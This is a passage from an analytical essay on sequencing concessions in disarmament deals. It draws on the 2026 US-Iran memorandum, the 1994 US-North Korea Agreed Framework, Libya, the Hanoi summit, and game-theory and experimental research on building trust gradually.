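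By Kydd's standard, the waiver was a weak signal. The closure of the strait had cut the world's oil supply, so the United States had a reason to let Iranian oil reach the market even if it meant to abandon the deal later. The waiver would also expire within two months. Moving American forces away from Iran would have been more convincing, since a government planning another attack would want them nearby, but the memorandum put that step after the final deal. Washington would also use those forces to respond if Iran cheated, which was an obvious reason to delay moving them.

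The early benefits don't seem to have impressed Iranian hardliners either. Iran International's *Trump signs hard copy of US-Iran agreement at Versailles dinner* quotes one who complained that Iran's only gain was the temporary lifting of a blockade Washington had imposed during the negotiations. He wrote on the day the text came out, before the oil waiver, so his reaction is at most a hint about how relief affects the factions in Reardon's theory. It does suggest that a provider gets little credit for removing a penalty it has just imposed.

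### The dispute over frozen funds

The two governments disagreed most sharply about Iranian money frozen abroad, part of it in Qatar. Washington said Iran had to earn the money's release through compliance, while Tehran said the United States had promised to release it without conditions.

The texts in circulation didn't settle the matter, partly because they punctuate paragraph 11 differently. In NPR's copy, the United States promises to make the funds available "upon the implementation of this MoU", and the next sentence says that the two sides will agree on procedures for the release during the negotiations. In the version sent to Congress, which Dawn reproduces, the first sentence ends before the quoted words, so they apply to the agreement on procedures, and the promise to release the funds has no stated condition.

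Axios' *READ* (2026), a transcript of a US official reading the document aloud, has the same sentence break as NPR's version, but Axios warns that its punctuation may be inexact. An Iranian news agency also reported that both sides had signed a Persian version as an official text.

Neither English version makes the money depend on inspections or uranium, which helps Iran's case. But both leave the procedures to later talks, so it is hard to argue that the United States had to pay on the day of signing. Paragraph 13 made the problem worse by allowing negotiations on a final deal to start only once the parties had begun to carry out five earlier paragraphs, including the one on frozen funds. On a strict reading, Iran could refuse to discuss its uranium until the release had begun, while the United States could refuse to begin the release until negotiators had agreed on procedures. The two sides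 opened talks in Switzerland anyway, but the clause gave each a reason to say the other was late.

American officials gave their interpretation as soon as the text was public. According to Iran International, they said that Iran had asked for the money on signing but had then accepted that it would depend on good behaviour. They said Washington might release some during the talks if Iran took concrete steps, including nuclear ones. *What's in the MOU* (The Express Tribune, 2026) quotes a senior official comparing the memorandum to a dial, with economic relief going up as Iran's behaviour improved.

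On 23 June, The National's *Iran says agreement reached with US to release $12 billion* (2026) reported Tehran's claim of a deal, which Washington had not confirmed. A week later, a US official told the New York Post that Iran had received no frozen funds and would get none until it met the memorandum's requirements. TASS's *Iran has not yet gained access to $6 bln of its assets* relayed the official's account that Iran wanted a lump sum, while the United States wanted to release the money in stages as the talks progressed and pay it directly to suppliers of humanitarian goods.

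A lump sum would have left the United States with most of the risk. Staged payments would have shifted much of it to Iran, which would have had to keep making concessions in the hope of the next instalment.

### The breakdown in July

By 8 July the two countries were exchanging fire again, and Trump had declared the memorandum "over". Ali Vaez, Iran project director at the International Crisis Group, told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that the parties had agreed on broad principles and postponed the question of "who moves first, and what exactly counts as compliance". Washington saw economic relief as leverage, to be granted in return for Iranian steps, while Tehran saw it as already owed. Each would therefore conclude that the other was taking its concessions and giving nothing back.

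Vaez also thought that the ambiguities had made the agreement possible. They let the United States and Iran sign without either giving in, but only postponed the standoff that Fearon describes until the weeks after the signing. By then the two countries were in what Ryan Bohl, an analyst at the RANE Network, called "a negotiation under fire", arguing over missed obligations as well as terms while their armed forces were close to each other in the Gulf.

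The order of the steps was only one cause of the collapse. Bohl said Iran expected the memorandum to lead to formal recognition of its control over the strait, while the Americans considered this out of the question. The memorandum committed Iran only to its "best efforts" on safe passage, and to free passage for just 60 days. Israel, which had fought alongside the United States, kept attacking Lebanon even though the text declared an end to operations there. According to Bohl, Washington took the issue seriously only after Iran threatened to close the strait again and attacked Israel.

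The memorandum with Iran can't show whether front-loading works in a nuclear deal. It was mainly a ceasefire, and Stuster (2026), in *Ceasefire Without End*, argued the day after the presidents signed it that it would end the conflict without ending the war. The oil waiver had been in force for little more than two weeks when Trump declared the agreement over, and Iran's main nuclear steps weren't due until a final deal. So we don't know whether Iran would have kept selling oil and stalled, or whether the relief would have made it more willing to give up its uranium. Withholding the waiver might have worked no better, because Iran might have refused to sign.

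### From seven days to two

By autumn, both sides had taken back much of what they gave in June. Iran's conditions for reopening the strait included restoring the oil waivers, lifting the naval blockade and removing sanctions the United States had added since the memorandum. The United States had evidently been able to reverse the early benefits it gave Iran, apart from whatever Iran had already earned from oil sales.

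Iran responded by asking for a clearer order, with the United States going first. On 26 September, Sputnik's *Iran Offers 7-Day Hormuz Reopening Plan to US* (2026) reported that Tehran had sent Washington a seven-day plan through Qatar. If the United States met Iran's conditions, the strait would reopen on the sixth day and negotiations would resume on the seventh. Trump publicly rejected the plan. According to press accounts summarised in Mediafax's Romanian report *Iranul ar putea redeschide Strâmtoarea Ormuz în două zile*, the two sides disagreed mainly over the order of steps. Iran wanted Washington to honour its earlier commitments before any wider talks, while the United States wanted to deal with the nuclear programme from the start.

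On 1 November, Araghchi announced the two-day version, which kept the same order. He said mediators had suggested a shorter timetable because the US elections were close, according to *وزير الخارجية الايراني*, from the Hezbollah broadcaster Al-Manar.

The November plan put more of the benefits first than the June memorandum did. In June, Washington was to lift the blockade over the same month that Iran reopened the strait, so each could slow down if the other did. In November, Iran wanted every American step to come before its own, and shortening the timetable did not reduce the amount at risk. If Iran failed to open the strait, Washington could restore a blockade on the third day but could not recover money Iran had already moved.

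Some of the conditions were also hard to meet in a day. Africanews' *Iran proposes two-day plan to reopen Strait of Hormuz* (2026) lists new navigation routes through the strait and an end to regional wars, including the one in Lebanon. Ending the wars depended on Israel, which had no part in the plan. Iran could have received the money and the waivers and still said that the first day's work was unfinished. The plan specified who moves first, which was Vaez's question, but it left much open to dispute about what counted as compliance.

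The two governments did not even agree on what Iran was offering. The US military maintained that the strait was open, according to Gulf News' *Iran offers '2-day plan' to reopen Hormuz amid US talks*. On the day Araghchi announced the plan, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that two tankers had hit mines on a route that Iran did not authorise. If Washington believed the strait was open, it had little reason to offer Iran anything for reopening it.

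Araghchi also said that the memorandum was no longer on the table and that Iran had received no American reply to the new plan. He ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad but was willing to consider some of the mediators' ideas for it (El Balad, *خطة اليومين..وزير الخارجية الإيراني يكشف شرط بلاده لفتح مضيق هرمز*, in Arabic). Diluting the uranium inside Iran, the minimum set in June, would stay within that limit. On 29 November, the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran, US yet to reach point of implementing two-day plan* (2026) quoted him as saying that the two sides were not yet ready to carry out the plan, and Iran was still waiting for the United States to go first when December began.

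## Restraint first

A provider can protect itself by making the recipient go first, which in the worked example moves the whole exposure of 60 to the recipient. The recipient then also has a strong motive to finish, since it loses the reward if it stops, but only if it believes the provider will deliver that reward.

### Why late payment is a strong incentive

Suppose the provider promises to deliver all the benefits, worth 100, after ten rounds of restraint. At the start, the recipient expects to gain 40 from completing the deal. After nine rounds, it would lose 94 by stopping, because the last round reduces its payoff by only 6 and the whole 100 is still to come. The recipient is therefore least tempted to cheat at the end, whereas it was most tempted then when the provider opened each round. It also needs no outside value to keep it from cheating.

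Ray proves a much more general result. In his model, a principal (the provider) and an agent (the recipient) make a series of agreements. The principal can decline to make a new agreement but must carry out the current one, while the agent can default at any time.

Ray's example of an employer and a worker shows how delaying pay helps. The employer pays at the start of each month, so the worker could take the money and shirk, but he would then fire her. If keeping the job is worth 10 more to her than losing it, he can ask for up to 10 worth of effort. If he moves 5 of this month's pay to next month, she has 15 to lose, and he can ask for up to 15 worth of effort. The extra output can leave both of them better off.

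The employer can keep deferring pay until he has promised the worker all remaining profit. Ray concludes that every efficient agreement of this kind eventually becomes the one best for the agent, however little bargaining power the agent had at the start. That power affects how long the agent has to wait, since a strong principal can impose a long early phase in which the agent gets almost nothing, while an agent with all the bargaining power gets the best terms immediately.

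The result has limits even if the principal keeps its word. An agent who cares enough about the future won't default anyway, so delaying its pay achieves nothing. An agent who cares much less about the future than the principal does may need its money early. Ray suspects this is often true of poor agents, and he leaves open which consideration would matter more. A government short of fuel and under sanctions could easily need payment early for the same reason.

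The late reward in Ray's model is also a stream of payments. The worker earns more each month for as long as she keeps working, so both sides always have something to withhold. But if a lump sum is due only after disarmament is complete, the recipient has already scrapped its last reactor and has nothing left to withhold if the money doesn't come.

### A provider that cannot bind itself

Ray asks why an employer wouldn't replace a worker with someone on starting pay once she becomes expensive. If replacing her costs him nothing, she can't trust the promise of later pay, and the best available agreement pays the same throughout. Late rewards become credible if finding and training a new worker is costly, or if future workers can see how he treated her and punish him for it. But late rewards disappear if the two sides renegotiate every period with the same bargaining power they had at the start.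 A disarming state may be even worse off, since each step reduces its bargaining power.

Thomas and Worrall's *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1990 working paper, published as an article in 1994) examines a case in which neither side can commit. A foreign company invests in a country each year, and the government can seize the output. If it does, the company never invests there again. The government cooperates only if its share this year, plus the value of what it expects later, at least matches the output it could seize. The company stays only if it expects at least to break even from then on.

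In their simplest example, good and bad years are equally likely. An investment of *I* produces 4√*I* in a good year and nothing in a bad one, so the most profitable investment is 1. The table shows the best contract for the company if both sides value next year's income at 80 per cent of this year's.

| Good years so far | Investment this year | Output if this year is good | Government's share of that output |
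|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.18 | 1.68 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 2.53 | 0 |
| Two | 0.90 | 3.79 | 1.12 |
| Three or more | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.33 |

The government lets the company take the whole output of the first two good years because the income the government expects later is worth as much as the output it could seize. As that income gets closer, the government is less tempted to seize the output, so the company can safely invest more.

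But the company can't put off payment for ever. If the two sides care less about the future (below about 67 per cent in this example), investment never reaches its most profitable level. The company then starts paying the government at the point where any further delay would make it prefer to walk away when payment came due.

A provider that can't bind itself faces the same limit. The recipient can believe a promise of later benefits only if the provider will still have enough to gain from the relationship when those benefits are due. In the worked example, if the recipient can't undo its restraint, the provider must have at least 60 to lose elsewhere, just as a recipient must when it receives all the benefits first.

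The person who makes the promise may also be out of office by then. An American president can promise a reactor in nine years, but a successor will have to deliver it and Congress may have to fund it.

### The order in the Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea tried a version of this order in the Agreed Framework, signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea had a small working reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium and was building two larger ones. It agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle all three in return for two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material. Until the first light-water reactor was ready, North Korea would receive fuel oil to replace the energy it had given up. The table follows the text in NTI's *US-DPRK Agreed Framework / Six-Party Talks* (1994).

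| When | North Korea | United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freeze its reactors and related plants, with IAEA monitoring | |
| Within three months | Reduce barriers to trade | Start oil deliveries, rising to 500,000 tons a year; reduce barriers to trade |
| Within six months, if possible | Readmit routine inspections at unfrozen sites once the two sides conclude a reactor supply contract | Conclude the supply contract |
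| After significant work on the reactors, but before their key nuclear parts arrive | Comply fully with IAEA inspection rules, including checks on its past production | |
| When the reactors are complete, with a target date of 2003 | Finish dismantling the old reactors and related plants | Finish the new reactors |
| No fixed date | Take steps towards a 1992 agreement with South Korea on a nuclear-free peninsula | Give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons |

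The two countries also promised to open liaison offices in each other's capitals and eventually to exchange ambassadors.

North Korea's freeze thus came before the oil, and it had to cooperate fully with inspectors before it received the most valuable parts of the reactors. Before the freeze, it received only assurances, including a letter from President Bill Clinton. The White House (1995) stressed that the supply contract the two sides concluded in December 1995 again required North Korea to comply with the inspection rules before any significant nuclear components arrived.

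Most of the benefits, by dollar value, were due late in the deal. The oil had cost about $222 million by July 1999, while the main reactor contract, signed that December, had a base value of $4.18 billion.

The restraint was less complete, because North Korea could lift the freeze on production and did not have to finish dismantling anything until the new reactors were complete. An article from History News Network argues that Washington nevertheless got what it most wanted up front, citing a US intelligence estimate that the programme could otherwise have grown to produce 30 bombs' worth of plutonium a year. The freeze was very valuable to Washington while it lasted, but neither side had a permanent hold on what it had bargained for, whether the plutonium programme or the reactors.

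### Late oil and later reactors

The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a consortium that the United States, Japan and South Korea founded in 1995, was responsible for supplying the oil and the reactors, but it soon ran short of money. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Jones, 1999), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, reported that oil shipments were irregular for the first three years because KEDO couldn't always pay for them. The delays mattered because 500,000 tons covered 45 per cent of North Korea's heavy fuel oil needs in 1996, as a KEDO consultant estimated. North Korea responded by stockpiling oil and had about 110,000 tons in storage by mid-1999.

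By 1998 KEDO was $47 million in debt and behind on its oil deliveries. Opening remarks in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-652* linked these problems to North Korea's decision to begin maintenance work on its closed plutonium separation plant. The work let North Korea warn Washington that the freeze could end, without actually ending it. But North Korea was sometimes partly to blame for late oil. The Arms Control Association suggested that North Korea's part in delaying one year's deliveries might explain its mild protest when KEDO missed the deadline.

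The reactors fell much further behind. The two sides had hoped to conclude the supply contract within six months but took almost fourteen. According to KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project*, the consortium signed the main construction contract in December 1999 and poured the foundations in August 2002, a few months before the target year for completion.

This delay also postponed part of North Korea's restraint, because it didn't have to satisfy the inspectors about its past nuclear activities until the reactors were well advanced. North Korea may have minded the delay less than the missed date suggests. In *Negotiating with North Korea*, Carlin and Lewis (2008) argue that the country valued a long construction project partly because the work would keep the United States involved and improve the chances of normal relations.

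### The collapse in 2002

The freeze covered plutonium, but a state can also make bomb material by enriching uranium. By 1999 and 2000, Carlin and Lewis write, American officials had signs that North Korea might be exploring this route. The Agreed Framework did not explicitly ban enrichment because Washington had decided to include nothing it couldn't verify.

US policy changed after George W. Bush became president in January 2001. According to the Arms Control Association, some officials still wanted to trade with North Korea, while others wanted to leave the Agreed Framework and pursue regime change. In March, Secretary of State Colin Powell said the United States was ready to resume missile talks, but Bush contradicted him the next day.

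Some officials also argued that North Korea was already in "presumptive breach". It had to satisfy IAEA inspectors before the key reactor parts arrived, and the IAEA expected its investigation to take several years. At the planned pace of construction, the parts would be ready long before the investigation was finished. Carlin and Lewis object that this argument turned a future deadline into a present violation. They seem right about the text, which did not require North Korea to start early. But the officials had found a flaw in the sequencing. The negotiators had made delivery conditional on an investigation that would take years, without saying when it had to begin.

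In October 2002, a US delegation under James Kelly went to Pyongyang and accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. A North Korean official gave an ambiguous answer that the Americans took as an admission. In November, KEDO's board decided to suspend oil deliveries starting in December. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003 and restarted Yongbyon. KEDO suspended work on the reactors in December 2003 and ended the project in 2006.

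Stopping the oil punished North Korea but also removed one of its reasons to keep the freeze. Thomas and Worrall mention an earlier case of the same problem. In 1963 the United States cut off aid to Sri Lanka for nationalising the petrol distribution facilities of three oil companies. Sri Lanka then took over almost all the other petrol distribution businesses, since it had no more aid to lose.

### Who defaulted first

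KEDO blames North Korea, citing its "continued and extended failure" to take the steps the reactor contract required. Carlin and Lewis mostly blame Washington. They count the freeze, its monitoring and the safe storage of spent fuel among the promises North Korea kept. The United States delivered oil and eased trade restrictions, but never opened a liaison office or gave the formal nuclear assurance. They say that senior Bush officials took office determined to end the agreement and that by early 2002, months before Kelly's visit, these officials were already using the enrichment programme as a reason to withhold oil money.

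Another Arms Control Association article presents North Korea as playing tit for tat, cooperating when Washington cooperated and retaliating when it didn't. In *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*, Pollack (2003) writes that both countries had abandoned their commitments by the end of 2002.

The answer depends partly on whether enrichment broke the deal. North Korea had promised in its 1992 agreement with South Korea not to possess enrichment facilities, and the Agreed Framework committed it to take steps to implement that agreement. Carlin and Lewis dismiss the Framework's clause as a late addition that South Korea wanted for symbolic reasons and that nobody meant as a ban on enrichment. Their account is useful because Carlin took part in the negotiations as a US official, but North Korea still signed the clause. A secret enrichment programme was at least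 contrary to the purpose of the deal.

The provider missed deadlines first, starting with the early oil shipments. North Korea then seems to have started looking for another route to a bomb while the freeze was still in force, and KEDO was the first to openly stop meeting a central obligation. Carlin and Lewis admit that they don't know why North Korea turned to enrichment. It may have planned to cheat from the start, or it may have been hedging because it no longer expected to receive the reactors. If it was hedging, doubts about benefits scheduled late in the deal would have caused some of the cheating that scheduling them late was supposed to prevent.

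The order of the steps did limit what each side lost. The United States and its partners lost the oil and an unfinished building site, but North Korea never received the key nuclear parts. North Korea lost eight years of plutonium production but kept its reactor and spent fuel, and could resume work within weeks. Had it dismantled Yongbyon first, it would have been in a much weaker position when Washington changed its mind.

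### Libya

Libya went much further and faster. In December 2003 its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In January 2004 American aircraft flew the most sensitive nuclear equipment and documents out of the country, and in March a ship carried away most of the rest.

US relief followed in stages. Washington lifted its ban on travel to Libya in February, most trade sanctions in April, and the remaining general economic sanctions in September, when it also released frozen Libyan assets. It took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. The large economic benefits therefore came only a few months after the equipment had left. Libya began receiving relief before it had finished its part of the deal, and it could see the United States carrying out its own part as the work went on.

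Two features made this easier than in North Korea. Libya had bought centrifuges for enriching uranium but had few of them working and no bomb, so it gave up only an uncertain future capability. Washington could also deliver most of its side by signing orders, rather than spending a decade building reactors. Sanctions relief was also linked to Libya's settlement over the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing, so the weapons deal doesn't fully explain it.

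American officials came to use "the Libya model" for a deal in which a state quickly gives up its whole programme, lets foreigners remove the equipment, and receives most of the benefits afterwards. The phrase acquired a second meaning in 2011, when NATO countries and their partners bombed Gaddafi's forces during an uprising and rebels killed him that October. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to leave the country defenceless.

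Donald Trump and his national security adviser, John Bolton, used the two different meanings in 2018, before Trump's first summit with Kim Jong Un. Bolton said on television that he had the Libya of 2003 and 2004 in mind for North Korea. Trump then distanced himself from the idea, but he described Libya as a country that the United States had destroyed and suggested that North Korea could expect the same if it refused a deal. That comment is unlikely to have reassured Kim about disarming first.

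The United States had lifted the sanctions years before the 2011 intervention, and the bombing was a response to the uprising, so the intervention doesn't show that the United States failed to reward Libya's restraint. We also don't know whether Libya would have had a usable weapon by then if it had kept its programme. But sanctions relief could not replace whatever protection the programme might have offered.

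Ray's theory suggests that the presence of other agents, who were watching in this case, should help a principal make credible promises, because it would lose their trust if it mistreated one of them. The United States and its allies attacked Libya anyway. They probably didn't regard the air campaign as a breach of the 2003 bargain, but North Korea's leaders could still treat it as evidence about what happens after disarmament. Nezam wrote in The Diplomat that nobody "with a nuclear button" had ever been dethroned. This is too broad, since leaders of nuclear states have fallen to domestic rivals, but it is fair if limited to overthrow by foreign attack.

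### Hanoi

By the time Trump and Kim met again in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019, North Korea had tested nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. Kim, with China's support, wanted what Nezam calls "phased, synchronized" steps. The United States had long wanted North Korea to give up its nuclear assets quickly.

After the talks ended without an agreement, North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, told reporters that Kim had offered to dismantle all the plants at Yongbyon that produced plutonium and uranium, with American experts present. In return, Ri said, North Korea wanted the UN Security Council to lift the parts of five sanctions resolutions from 2016 and 2017 that affected civilian life. Trump said Kim had wanted the sanctions lifted "in their entirety".

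The two accounts are closer than they sound. North Korea was asking for relief from five of the resolutions, fewer than half, but those five contained most of the restrictions on its ordinary trade, including limits on coal and textile exports. The request therefore covered nearly all of the sanctions' economic value.

Trump said Yongbyon wasn't enough, because the United States knew of other sites. Bolton said afterwards that Trump had given Kim a paper that defined denuclearisation much more broadly, to include chemical and biological weapons and ballistic missiles. Ri said the Americans had insisted on one more step beyond Yongbyon.

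The sequence Kim proposed looked dangerous to Washington because North Korea would have kept its existing weapons and any undeclared plants while its export income recovered. The United States could not easily have restored the UN sanctions, because a new resolution would have needed the consent of China and Russia. The relief would also have removed much of the pressure for a second deal covering the weapons.

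The American order looked dangerous to Kim for similar reasons. If he gave up the weapons, or all the plants that could replace them, he would have little leverage left to insist on relief. Nezam had also cited the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal, and the possibility that any new president would change course, as reasons to doubt a guarantee of Kim's security. Ri said that North Korea cared more about security than sanctions but had asked for sanctions relief because it thought the United States would find military concessions harder to make.

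The two leaders also disagreed about conditions and about how much relief a given amount of restraint should earn, which a better sequence alone could not have settled. But giving up Yongbyon in return for the lifting of most trade sanctions would have been a large first exchange, and each side worried about what it could still demand afterwards.

### What a weaker party will accept

Critics of back-loading say it only moves the risk to the recipient, who is often less able to bear it. The worked example supports them, since a recipient that must disarm first needs the same 60 per cent confidence in its partner as a provider that delivers benefits first.

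Defenders reply that a weak recipient may rationally accept these terms because refusing is worse. Suppose the recipient loses 30 from continued sanctions if there is no deal, and a completed deal would end them. If the recipient disarms and the provider delivers the benefits, the recipient gains 40. If the provider cheats, the recipient loses 60 from its restraint and 30 from the continued sanctions, or 90 in total. It should accept if it thinks the provider is at least about 46 per cent likely to deliver.

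Pressure therefore makes the recipient more willing to go first, but by less than one might expect, because a provider that cheats can leave the sanctions in place. The loss from having no deal would have to reach 100 before the threshold fell to 30 per cent. Pressure does not make the provider more likely to deliver the benefits, and may make it less likely, since a provider that gained the restraint through pressure could decide that it would lose less by applying more pressure than by delivering them.

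The reply explains Libya fairly well. Gaddafi had spent years under sanctions, had little working equipment to lose, and could expect relief within months. It also explains why the same demand failed in Hanoi. North Korea already had the bomb and China's support, so it had a much better alternative to a deal than Libya did. This fits Ray's result that an agent with more bargaining power waits less time for its reward. Trump left Hanoi with the sanctions intact and Kim kept Yongbyon, and each apparently preferred that outcome to the sequence the other had proposed.

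## Cutting the exchange into small reciprocal steps

Splitting an exchange into small rounds means neither side has to take the kind of large first step that Trump and Kim refused to take in Hanoi. In the worked example, using ten rounds reduced the provider's exposure from 60 to 6, but the recipient still needed a reason outside the exchange to complete the last round.

In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling argued for dividing promises. Two parties might each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same, but whoever pays first can be cheated, so neither pays. If they divide the million into a hundred instalments, each can test the other's good faith for $10,000.

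Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because a party that cheats would lose later agreements worth more than the immediate gain. Two parties who will never deal with each other again can create a similar incentive by dividing one agreement into parts, so that cheating on one part risks losing the rest. The last-round problem remains, because at the final part there is nothing later to lose.

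He also recommended striking minor bargains for practice before negotiating a major one. A government that proposes a deal may look desperate for it, and the other side may demand more in return. If the two have often compromised before, a new proposal reveals less about how badly either side wants the deal.

### Steps without a negotiated exchange

The psychologist Charles Osgood went further in a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, proposing that a government begin without waiting for an agreement. He called his method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. The government publicly announces a conciliatory step before taking it, presents it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to reciprocate in some form. It keeps taking such steps for a considerable time, even if the other side doesn't respond at first. The Belfer Center's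 *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* explains that each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security.

President John F. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed that summer. Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center, but that doesn't show the book persuaded him. The United States and the Soviet Union had already been discussing a test ban for years.

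Schelling's version was stricter than Osgood's. Heinrich, in *Nuclear Weapons, Unilateral Steps, and Gradualism*, quotes him on a proposal "embodied in unilateral action" that continues only while the other side matches it. If a government loses 6 on each step and the rival never replies, it stops after losing 6 under Schelling's version but loses 30 if it follows Osgood's for five steps. Osgood's persistence makes sense if the rival is likely to dismiss a single concession as a trick, but the government loses more if the rival was never going to reply.

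Both versions avoid the haggling over order that Fearon describes, because one side just starts. Heinrich adds that formal arms talks are slow, give many domestic actors a chance to block the result, and imply that the parties are equals, which some governments refuse to concede. The weakness of informal steps is that the parties haven't agreed on what counts as a reply. A government might retire ten obsolete missiles and believe it has answered a generous gesture, while its rival thinks the missiles were going to be scrapped anyway.

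### Small stakes as a test of the partner

Equal rounds limit what a cheat can take. Starting with very small rounds might also reveal who the cheats are before much is at stake. The economist Joel Watson developed this idea in two papers, from 1999 and 2002. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) summarises the main result, which is that trustworthy partners can always build lasting cooperation by starting small, however little they trusted each other at first.

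Their own model has a principal (the provider) and an agent (the recipient). In each round the principal chooses the stakes, *α*, anywhere from 0 to 1. If the agent cooperates, both earn *α* and play continues. If the agent betrays the principal, it gains *αx*, the principal loses *αc*, and the relationship ends. Only the agent knows *x*, its gain from betrayal at full stakes.

Let *δ* be the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. An agent will cooperate at full stakes forever if *x* is no more than 1/(1 − *δ*). In Hua and Watson's numerical illustration, *δ* is about 0.905, so the threshold is about 10.5. Agents with a larger *x* will betray at some point, and the principal wants them to do so early.

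They will do so only if waiting isn't worthwhile. An agent prefers betraying now to betraying in the next round, when the stakes will be *α*′, if

*α*′/*α* ≤ (*x* − 1)/(*δx*)

The stakes must not rise too fast. An agent with an *x* of 30 will betray at once only if the stakes rise by no more than about 6.8 per cent a round. For an agent with an *x* of 11.5, who barely counts as a cheat, the limit is 0.9 per cent. Whatever the value of *x*, the limit stays below growth by a factor of 1/*δ* a round, here a rise of about 10.5 per cent.

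That makes testing slow. If the principal starts at a tenth of full stakes and raises them by 6.8 per cent a round, it needs 35 rounds to reach full stakes. With discounting, the relationship is worth about 2.4 to a trustworthy agent, compared with 10.5 if the two had started at full stakes. The stakes must rise even more slowly if the cheat is more patient, because a government that cares almost as much about next year as about this one can comply with small tests and wait until it has more to gain by cheating.

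The worked example is an extreme case because it assumes that nobody discounts the future. A recipient that plans to default eventually would do so in the first round, rather than wait for the second, only if the second round were at most 60 per cent as large as the first. If the stakes were rising, it would never default in the first round. Early compliance therefore shows mainly that the recipient is not impatient to cheat.

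The principal may also undermine the test by raising the stakes too soon. Suppose the plan calls for every cheat to betray in the first round. Once an agent has cooperated in that round, the principal will be sure that it is trustworthy and will want to go straight to full stakes. A cheat that expects this will cooperate once and betray in round two. Hua and Watson therefore look for plans that the principal would not want to change midway. In these plans, the stakes start small and rise gradually to the maximum, and good agents never betray.

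They also find the opposite temptation. If the principal expects all the cheats to betray when the stakes reach their maximum, it will want to repeat the last safe round instead of going on. A provider that keeps asking for one more confidence-building measure before the main exchange may be doing the same.

### A schedule that supports compliance

The size of the steps can also affect whether a recipient wants to finish. In 2001 Langlois and Langlois modelled phased international agreements in which the schedule itself encourages compliance, so the parties do not rely entirely on goodwill or an outside enforcer. The basic idea is that the remaining steps should be worth more to a party than what it could save by skipping its current one.

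For the worked example we can write this as a condition. Let *s* be the share of the exchange in the current step, *R* the share still to come after it, and *W* the recipient's outside value. The provider has already paid for the current step, so the recipient performs if

60*s* ≤ 40*R* + *W*

Large steps are therefore easier to secure early, when *R* is large. The table applies the condition to four schedules in which the provider moves first in every round.

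| Size of each step, as a percentage of the exchange | Provider's largest exposure | Outside value needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten steps of 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 7, 10, 16, 27, 40 | 4.2 | 24 |
| 40, 27, 16, 10, 7 | 24 | 4.2 |
| 5, 37, 26, 15, 10, 7 | 20.2 | 4.2 |

Reversing the order of the five steps swaps the two figures. This is the same tradeoff as putting an indivisible step first or last. Five steps of decreasing size need less outside value than ten equal steps, but the provider risks 24 at the start.

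The last schedule begins with a small trial, so the provider loses only 3 if the recipient defaults immediately. The large steps still happen while much of the exchange lies ahead. Negotiators who worry about both an unreliable partner and an unfinished deal might therefore prefer small steps at each end and large ones in between, if they can choose the sizes.

### What laboratory experiments add

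*Incremental approaches to establishing trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson, 2008) tested whether people build trust in small steps and whether doing so helps them. It compared four versions of an investment game in which one player sends money to another and hopes for a return. In the first, the sender could make small investments that increased each time. In the second, each investment had to be smaller than the one before. In the third, the sender could choose any amount, and the fourth allowed only a single exchange.

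The results were mixed. Repeated exchange generally produced more cooperation than a single exchange, and participants who could choose seemed to prefer building up gradually. The evidence for dividing the exchange into steps is therefore clearer than the evidence for making each step larger than the last.

Participants in other experiments also chose to start small. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had players meet twice in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. The players could decide how to split the stakes between the two meetings. Hua and Watson, summarising the published version, report that players kept the first stakes small to achieve cooperation.

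*One Step at a Time* randomly assigned participants to three versions of a game in which they decided whether to contribute to a shared project. The required contribution was high throughout in the first version, jumped from low to high after a few periods in the second, and rose slowly to the high level in the third. Participants coordinated best at the high level when the requirement had risen slowly. But in this minimum-effort game, people who expect everyone else to contribute have no reason to hold back. The result therefore concerns confidence that others will join in, and is less informative about a partner who profits from cheating.

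*Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) provides the most useful evidence on the drawbacks of going slowly. Its game had no fixed end, and senders did not know whether receivers were trustworthy. In one version senders could choose among several levels of trust, while in the other they had to trust fully or not at all. In both theory and experiments, gradual trust sometimes left the two players with less in total than the all-or-nothing choice did.

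In the worked example, suppose the provider thinks the recipient is 90 per cent likely to be honest, and a dishonest recipient would default at the first opportunity. Delivering everything at once is worth 30 to the provider on average, and ten rounds are worth about 35. If going slowly reduces the gain from a completed deal by more than about 15 per cent, the single exchange is better. At 60 per cent confidence, the single exchange is worth nothing on average and ten rounds are worth almost 22, so the provider can accept a great deal of delay. Small steps are most valuable between parties who would otherwise refuse to deal, as in most nuclear negotiations.

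Experiments of this kind typically recruit students and pay them small sums. They can show that people understand gradual trust and use it without instruction, and they can reveal when a theory predicts behaviour badly. They are much less useful for estimating how often a government would cheat, because a government that is cheated may become easier to invade, and it may need its army's consent to make the next move.

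It is not even clear which way small sums bias the results. In *Trust among Strangers*, Ho and Weigelt (2004) ran a trust game with several stages and were surprised to find that people were more trusting and more trustworthy when the stakes were larger, though even those stakes were tiny compared with those of a disarmament deal. Participants were also more reluctant to trust in later stages than in earlier ones, as one would expect if they were worried about the end of the game.

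### The Trilateral Statement

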